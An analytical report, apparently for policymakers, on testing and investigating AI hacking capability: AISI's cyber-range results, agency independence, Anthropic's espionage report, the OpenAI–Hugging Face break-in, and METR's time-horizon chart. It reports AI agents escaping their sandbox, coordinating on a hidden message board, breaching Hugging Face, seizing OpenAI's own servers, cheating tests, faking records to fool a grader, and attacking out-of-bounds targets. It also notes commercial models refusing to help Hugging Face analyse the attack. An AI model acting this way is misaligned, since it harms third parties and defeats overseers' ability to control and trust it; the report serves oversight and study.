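Even slightly alert defenders could matter a great deal in a long attack. Suppose a company had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder at each of the 32 steps. An attacker would get through all 32 unnoticed only about 19% of the time. If Mythos could complete the steps in 30% of attempts, it would succeed unnoticed in about 6%, so someone who attacked a hundred such companies would still expect about six successes. The 5% is invented, and AISI's test can't show whether the real figure is 1% or 50%. It also can't show whether a model would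 behave more quietly if it had a reason to.

AISI may also have underestimated Mythos. It capped how much computing each attempt could use, and the model's results were still improving at the cap.

### What the April test supported

AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Computing reported this under an alarming headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, while the journalist Tom Quinn wrote that Anthropic's claim was not yet settled.

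Both accounts are defensible because Anthropic made more than one claim. AISI's results support the claim that Mythos was a clear improvement on earlier models. They provide much less evidence about whether it could find unknown flaws in real software better than almost anyone. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) treated AISI's analysis as support for that second claim, but the flaws that developers confirmed and fixed are more direct evidence for it. The simulation didn't test Anthropic's warning that the consequences for economies and national security could be severe.

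An official could compare three possibilities: Mythos can break into well-defended networks, it can break into only weak ones, or it is no better than its predecessors. AISI's result is about equally likely under the first two, so she learns almost nothing about which of them is right. The result would be quite surprising under the third, so she can largely rule that out. The test therefore supported a weaker claim than Anthropic's and left Anthropic's claim open.

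She could still approve of the restricted release, because Anthropic bore much of the cost and defenders gained time to repair their software. In July AISI estimated that the leading downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. If that gap held, the defenders' head start would end between August and November.

AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good records of activity. These measures would be worth taking even if the company's claims about Mythos had turned out to be mostly exaggeration.

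### Stronger locks in December

AISI spent five months building a harder test, a network called Zero Energy with much better security and no planted route through it. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had got through in every attempt they completed.

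| Report | Model | Simulated network | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakly defended company | 0 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Weakly defended company | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Weakly defended company | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Industrial site | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
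| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limits. Zero Energy had automatic protection, but still no people or AI systems to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also made a mistake in setting up the network, which gave the models a better starting position than it intended. It had tested the models without their usual safeguards. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK agency that advises organisations on computer security, said that the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-secured organisation. The result also didn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

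The December test showed that better security settings weren't enough to stop the newest models in a simulation, which answered part of the question left from April. But nobody had yet tested those models against human defenders in a simulation. Real attacks may eventually provide better evidence. In late November an AI-assisted attack took many of the UK's online benefits services offline for days, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, but the government hadn't said who was responsible.

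AISI now has a small track record of its own. Its prediction about Zero Energy was wrong within the year. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI underestimated the models each time, which is some evidence against the suspicion that a body set up to study AI's dangers will exaggerate them.

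### How independent AISI is

The British government set up AISI in 2023, after putting £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and has grown since. It does its own testing, unlike the US Congress's old Office of Technology Assessment, which couldn't run laboratories.

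In Pielke's terms, AISI is mainly a science arbiter. DSIT's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's report on AI trends isn't meant to make policy recommendations. After the December test, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations what to do about the result. Someone can therefore accept AISI's measurements while disputing the centre's advice.

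AISI relies on voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release, so a company that disliked a report could withhold its next model. This gives AISI a reason to be lenient with them. If it were giving in to that pressure, it would probably avoid publishing embarrassing results or hide the names of the models. In 2024 it published results for five models without naming them, but by 2026 it was naming the models in its results.

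AISI also published an embarrassing result about OpenAI in September 2026. It had tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise before its release, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the exercise's limits in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

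The 29.2% isn't purely a measure of disobedience, because Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes took as approval. The older models never asked. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in bounds, Astra still occasionally attacked others. AISI's main reservation was that Astra might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI thought similar behaviour was possible outside a simulation, but didn't claim to know how often it would happen.

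AISI can't stop a release, and OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on the market about two weeks before the December findings came out. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested an earlier version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. The prime minister saw the findings before he said, on 30 November, that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. He got them unusually quickly compared with Congress, which sometimes waited 18 months for a technology assessment, but customers were already using the model.

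Readers also can't tell what AISI has chosen not to publish. Its list of posts up to October 2026 includes reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI but not from Google, even though Google DeepMind is based in London and has a research agreement with AISI. There may be an innocent explanation, such as which models the companies offered, but a list of every model AISI had tested would make it easier to rule out favouritism.

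Testing AI for dangerous abilities can be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. AISI had given its own agents access to the live internet. In 10 of 122 attempts at one challenge, the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI disclosed the incident and later described changes to its security. It would have had trouble justifying silence because it demands openness from companies, but the incident gives those companies a reasonable argument for restricting its access.

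AISI also has to check how models got their scores. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's finding that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests by doing something out of bounds or explicitly forbidden. A model that reaches the goal this way hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure, so someone has to read the records of what it did.

Ministers decide what AISI studies. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious crime and national security, and wouldn't work on bias or freedom of speech. Its tests of hacking and biological weapons fitted the new focus. But someone worried mainly about AI systems that discriminate against job applicants could reasonably feel that the institute had stopped working for her. She would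 have less reason to see its tests as legitimate, in Cash and colleagues' sense, even if they were as accurate as before.

On the day Kyle announced the new name, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. AISI is therefore part of a department that wants help and investment from AI companies. Its reports show no obvious sign of pressure from that interest, but no law guarantees its independence, and a future minister could narrow its work again.

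### The American institute and the Super Intelligence Force

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in 2023, with a much smaller starting budget of about $10 million. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency Amodei had suggested should oversee testing. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would still test models under voluntary agreements with American companies, and the government also wanted it to assess foreign rivals.

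President Trump's AI plan, published the following month, called for research into whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's views. In September CAISI reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download them, were less capable than leading American ones and easier to misuse. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick said the report showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted.

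Critics such as Eric Hartford, who develops open models, accused CAISI of turning ordinary weaknesses in an open model into a security scare. CAISI had included an open American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in its comparison, which partly answers this objection. The objection is stronger for the test of political slant, because CAISI looked harder for Chinese government narratives than for American ones. Politicians had chosen the question before testing began, and the minister who announced the results was also promoting American products. The measurements could still be accurate, and another laboratory could repeat many of them because DeepSeek's models are freely available.

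AISI's work supports CAISI's findings on capability. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. Because they did the work together, this isn't fully independent confirmation, but AISI's own comparison that month also put DeepSeek's latest model several months behind. Neither result helps settle the argument about political slant.

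The two institutes had also published joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, before CAISI changed its name. AISI's list of posts shows only one joint report on a named model since then, the test of Kimi K3. CAISI may be giving the government private reports on American models, but a legislator who sees only the public reports can't judge whether it treats American and Chinese models the same way. CAISI could most simply answer doubts about its neutrality by publishing the same tests for both countries' models, including results that embarrass American companies.

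On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, one each from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None of them is from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) prints the full announcement, which doesn't mention CAISI and says the Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

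The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It will also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Force isn't a conventional regulator, as Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes, and the announcement didn't give it a laboratory.

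Clayton is a lawyer with no background in the technology industry, so he will have to rely on others to judge technical claims. The president has also asked him to keep America ahead, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". A finding that an American model was too dangerous to release would make staying ahead harder. CAISI could supply him with tests, but its director would have to report any unwelcome results to an administration that has already told the centre which country's models it is worried about.

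## The espionage report and the Hugging Face break-in: who investigates an AI incident

Nobody can rerun an AI incident the way another laboratory can repeat a test of a model, so investigators have to work from whatever records survive, and most of those usually belong to the company whose model was involved. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that only Anthropic, the victims and some authorities could check. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which had its own records and disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

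### The espionage campaign Anthropic reported

Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that in mid-September it had caught hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer systems. It called the group GTG-1002 and said the Chinese state sponsored it. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Over ten days it banned the accounts it found, and it told the authorities and some of the organisations affected.

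Anthropic claimed that AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work, which set the attack apart from other hacking cases. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the person supplied about 3% or 4% of the time, yet Anthropic puts the human share of total effort at 10% to 20%. Counting actions would probably have made Claude's share higher still, because it made several requests a second. Weighting decisions by importance might have given the people a much larger share than Claude. Some measure may well give 80% to 90%, but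 a legislator can't tell which one Anthropic used.

The report describes the attack phase by phase, but it doesn't name a victim or say why Anthropic blamed China. It also leaves out indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that would let other organisations look for the same intruder. Security researchers complained because such lists are normal in their field and would have let them check part of the story. Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving these details out. Victims often don't want publicity, and the hackers mostly used common, freely available tools, whose traces might not have helped anyone much.

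Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which at first said that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second, when they had made thousands in total, often several per second. But Anthropic also admitted in the report that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as by claiming to have login details that didn't work. A company writing an advertisement would probably have left that out, so the admission makes the report more believable. It also makes the 80% to 90% figure less impressive, because some of Claude's work was useless.

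Politicians reacted within days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, warned on X that AI would destroy us unless Congress made regulating it an immediate priority. Yann LeCun replied that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Dario Amodei to testify. The report couldn't show whether Murphy or LeCun was right, and a hearing could help only if members asked for records rather than another description of the incident.

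Confirmation of the espionage report would have to come from a victim or from one of the authorities Anthropic notified. The Hugging Face break-in made the report more plausible because it showed that agents could carry out most of an intrusion by themselves. However, those agents used models from 2026, so the break-in is weak evidence of what Claude did in September 2025.

### The victim went public first

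Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network the previous weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

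OpenAI had been running a hacking test called ExploitGym, with its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but they got round both restrictions, set up a shared message board and used login details that other people had carelessly left online to get into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

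On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm flagged odd behaviour in OpenAI's own systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its records.

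This is much better evidence than anything in the GTG-1002 report. Two companies had each kept records without knowing what the other had, and the records matched. If OpenAI had played down the incident too much, Hugging Face could have contradicted it.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI published its report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, published a joint report. METR is better known for measuring how long a task AI can complete. Here, both nonprofits were acting as third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside a developer that test its models or investigate the models' behaviour.

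OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to investigate, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They interviewed nine researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, as well as about 1,300 transcripts showing what an agent did and how it reasoned about what to do next.

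The investigators had planned one two-day visit. For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they complained in their drafts that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search. They then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. An investigator who can run such a check doesn't have to take the company's word that it has handed over everything.

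But OpenAI still set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report except a broad account of the terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 raw quotations in the public one. METR negotiated a useful protection, a statement on the front page that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says otherwise.

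The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part and whether they hid what they were doing. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in July for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the bad behaviour, which was worth asking but also convenient for OpenAI. The investigators thought it did contribute, because the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

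METR's July proposal included other questions outside the scope agreed with OpenAI. METR and Redwood didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. The team also couldn't query the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers.

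The most important gap may be the week after the attack, from 13 to 19 July, when agents gained administrator control over a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. Platformer points out that this was outside METR's scope and that OpenAI says little about it. Some of those agents ran on a different unreleased model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was about to launch. A legislator worried about losing control of AI would probably be more interested in that week than in the one METR studied.

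### Scale and motive in the three accounts

METR and Redwood wrote a joint report, so there are three main accounts, including Hugging Face's. Hugging Face had published a longer technical report on 29 July.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Its own logs | Its own logs, and contact with Hugging Face | Messages and transcripts from OpenAI |
| Scale | More than 17,000 recorded events | 41 servers, four private code repositories | About 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of them in the attack |
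| Motive | Finding the test's answers | Looking up solutions, and working out how to satisfy the grader | Mostly learning how the grader worked |

The figures for scale don't conflict, because each account counts something different, but they don't confirm one another either. METR and Redwood didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and didn't check its claims, while OpenAI drew on their findings for its own. Where the two accounts agree, an official should treat them as somewhat stronger evidence than one account, but weaker than two independent ones. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its findings, but CrowdStrike was helping OpenAI's lawyers, so its job was to serve the company.

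The accounts differ more on motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to their test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents had worked it out within hours of finding one another on 8 July, three days before the attack.

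A mistake held the agents back. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic grader would fail anyone who got the answer by cheating, so they looked for information about the grader in order to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have just handed in the answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident, but it also says that most agents already had the answer and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because of the grader. Both explanations can be true if the search for solutions first led agents to outside websites and worry about the grader kept them there. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Redwood's short version of the joint report, says that learning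 about the grader was the most common reason agents gave for joining in, though some wanted solutions to particular tasks.

The agents' motive matters to someone writing rules. If the agents only wanted answers, companies could greatly reduce the problem by keeping answers where agents can't reach them. Agents that attack another company to hide their cheating from a grader are a harder problem, because people rely on graders and logs to find out what agents have done. Greenblatt adds, however, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

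The finding about motive is less certain than the finding about scale. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR says that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

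The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from a hacker, so it ran a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. METR and Redwood could have used another company's model to reread a sample of their transcripts and check whether Sol was too lenient towards related models. OpenAI would have had to share the transcripts outside the company or bring the other model in-house, and it might have refused.

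The companies' accounts also changed over the summer. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes one revision that replaced firm wording about answer keys with a more cautious statement about apparent connections. It argues that dated corrections are a good sign and that silent ones would be a failure. An official who briefed a minister in July would have needed to update the briefing in September.

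### METR's rules on money

METR doesn't take payment from companies for independent assessments, but it accepts free use of their models, which in this case was worth about $400,000. The investigators used it to read OpenAI's transcripts and couldn't have paid anyone's salary with it, so it is a much weaker inducement than the fee a company pays an ordinary auditor.

METR also depends on good relationships with AI developers, as it acknowledges in a footnote. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage the next company from inviting outside investigators. They write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and negotiating over what to remove, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone in response, though readers can't tell which sentences would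 otherwise have been sharper.

The investigators might also be inclined to overstate the threat. Cotra used to work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and she and Greenblatt had both written for years about AI systems escaping human control. People with that background may be quick to see a conspiracy of agents where someone else would see a badly designed test. An official can't assume that any such bias cancels out the pressure to be polite to OpenAI, since the two could affect different parts of the report. It is somewhat reassuring that METR spends pages on what might be wrong with its own work.

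METR could have refused to take part unless OpenAI widened the dates. An investigator with no legal powers has little else to bargain with, and refusing might have embarrassed OpenAI into agreeing. But refusing might also have left the public with only the companies' accounts, and then nobody outside OpenAI would have discovered that the agents already had their answers. METR was probably right to accept, though that argument would justify accepting almost any terms.

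### Telling the authorities

OpenAI announced its part in the break-in just one day after it made the connection, but its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several that the company missed or failed to act on.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the OpenAI incident didn't count. The law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. If the law had applied, the deadline would have depended entirely on what counts as discovery.

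| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did | 15 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't grasp its significance | 10 June |
| 27 June | Suspicious scanning, traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test could continue | 12 July |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | Shut the service down, then resumed tests on 7 July | 20 July |
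| 19 July | Unusual activity in its own systems | Stopped the test and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day | 3 August |

If the deadline were counted from the first date, the state would have heard a month before the attack on Hugging Face, but if it were counted from the second, it would have fallen during the attack. Even a timely report might not have helped, because the state would have needed someone who understood why a message board for agents was alarming, and OpenAI's own responders had not understood this.

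In October, Anthropic and the Trump administration also disagreed over how soon the company should have reported the incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic finished its reviews first, and a company has a fair reason to do so because early accounts are often wrong. But the owner of an affected website needs to know early, even if the details are wrong, so that it can check its systems. A rule could meet both needs by requiring a short notice at once and a full report later.

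No rule of that kind required companies to tell the public. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had no such incidents, or may have kept quiet about them. If officials punish the companies that disclose incidents and ignore the rest, companies will disclose less in the future.

### How air crash investigators work

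When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates without needing an invitation. It is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, and it can take charge of the wreckage and subpoena documents and testimony. The airline and the manufacturer usually take part because they know the aircraft best, but the board decides what to examine and writes the conclusions. OpenAI's engineers could have helped METR in the same way, without controlling the dates or the redactions.

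The board also keeps its work separate from blame. Under international rules, the purpose of a crash investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion liability. In the United States, people suing for damages can't use the board's accident reports as evidence, though courts can still find fault using other evidence. This makes it easier for engineers to admit mistakes, which would have mattered in an investigation of OpenAI because its staff had made several.

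Finally, airlines must immediately notify the board of accidents and of certain serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight. The Hugging Face break-in was more like one of these incidents than a crash. California's law mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophe, so it would miss most incidents of this kind, even though investigators could learn from them before people are hurt.

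No AI investigator has all three of these features. METR and Redwood come closest to separating their work from blame, because they were studying the agents' behaviour and could not punish anyone. They had no legal right to evidence. AISI has none either and relies on companies' consent. Police, courts and regulators can often demand documents, but usually to decide whether someone broke the law.

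The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and it lets the European Commission demand information from them. But the Commission can also fine these companies, so they will have lawyers vet every answer, which is likely to make the answers less candid.

A legal power to investigate would also remove the worry in METR's footnote that companies could be put off inviting investigators, because investigators would no longer need an invitation. Staffing a new board would be harder, since it would need people who can make sense of a thousand enormous transcripts, and many such people work for the companies or hope to. The board would also have to decide which incidents deserve its time, and AI incidents can be harder to recognise than plane crashes. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff looked at the agents' message board and decided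 to let the test go on.

Airliners also have to carry flight recorders that can survive a crash, and AI developers have no real equivalent. The agents in the July incident worked hard to falsify their own records because they thought the grader would read them. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked results, all small and easy to spot. Many others had gaps, partly because the agents' virtual computers had restarted and erased recent activity. METR found no sign that anything important had disappeared, but it couldn't rule it out. By 19 July the agents had enough control over OpenAI's systems that they could have altered the message board's records fairly easily.

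## How fast and how dangerous AI is becoming: charts, surveys and forecasts

Long before it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, METR was famous for a chart that plots the length of the tasks AI models can complete against the models' release dates. The line climbs steeply. People who warn about AI often cite the chart alongside surveys of AI researchers and forecasts of when AI will outdo human professionals. Busy officials may find numbers like these easier to use than testimony, but the numbers can change a lot when researchers count cheating differently or reword a question, and headlines rarely mention this.

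### From timed tasks to a curve

The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work, and when the model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person.

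METR first finds out how long each task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow person distorts less than the ordinary kind. Each model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

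p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. If t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%. Because the logarithms are base 2, b measures how sharply p falls each time the task length doubles.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80% on METR's original set of tasks. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so b × log2(289 ÷ 27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes about 3.42 doublings, so b is about 0.4. With that value, the curve predicts the success rate for a task of any length.

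| Length of task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

An employer who wanted four tasks in five done correctly could therefore give this model about half an hour's work at a time, not half a day's. The table also shows that success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded at 55% of 289-minute tasks instead of 50%, its horizon would have been about 407 minutes.

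A 50% success rate can combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. METR looked at how an earlier model, GPT-5, did on tasks close to its horizon of a little over two hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks it could do reliably could get much more out of the model than they would expect from the average.

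### Running out of long tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and revised its estimates, putting the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024 (METR, 2026).

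The individual horizons are much less certain. For Opus 4.5, the 95% interval on the original tasks ran from about 1.8 to 21 hours. The larger set narrowed this to between about 2.8 and 12 hours. But only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the other 26.

In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its analysis. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data, lists Opus 4.5's time horizon as about 4.9 hours at 50% success and 49 minutes at 80%. So the 80% horizon nearly doubled between the first estimate and the latest, although the model hadn't changed.

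By the summer the best models could complete most of METR's tasks, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In June it reported time horizons of 11, 71 and over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. An employer would want to count cheating as failure, while someone worried about hackers might care only whether the model got the result. The highest value is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

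Most people cite the chart for its trend, which has held up better than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the timings could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double and the slope stays the same. The slope could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

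Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though each is a tenfold increase. On METR's revised figures, models covered the easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The chart may therefore overstate how fast AI improved in those years, but the easy stretch can't explain the growth since then.

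A more basic complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. Each has clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, unlike most real jobs. Witkin also objects, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. He points out that in METR's original results no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, so that figure is weak evidence about today's models, but METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work.

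In November, METR tried to deal with both problems with a new set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They kept improving on tasks with checkable answers. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra and similar models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

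The split matters to officials because some dangers resemble the tidy tasks more than others do. A hacker finds out at once whether a stolen password works, while someone growing a virus may wait days to learn that a step failed, and may never learn why. The chart is probably a better guide to hacking risks than to biological ones.

### The chart against real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents succeed at its own research tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

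The 50% horizon at OpenAI in October was under four hours, compared with about a week on METR's new tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, whereas an OpenAI employee already knows the project and would need less time for the same work. But that seems unlikely to explain a difference of ten times or more.

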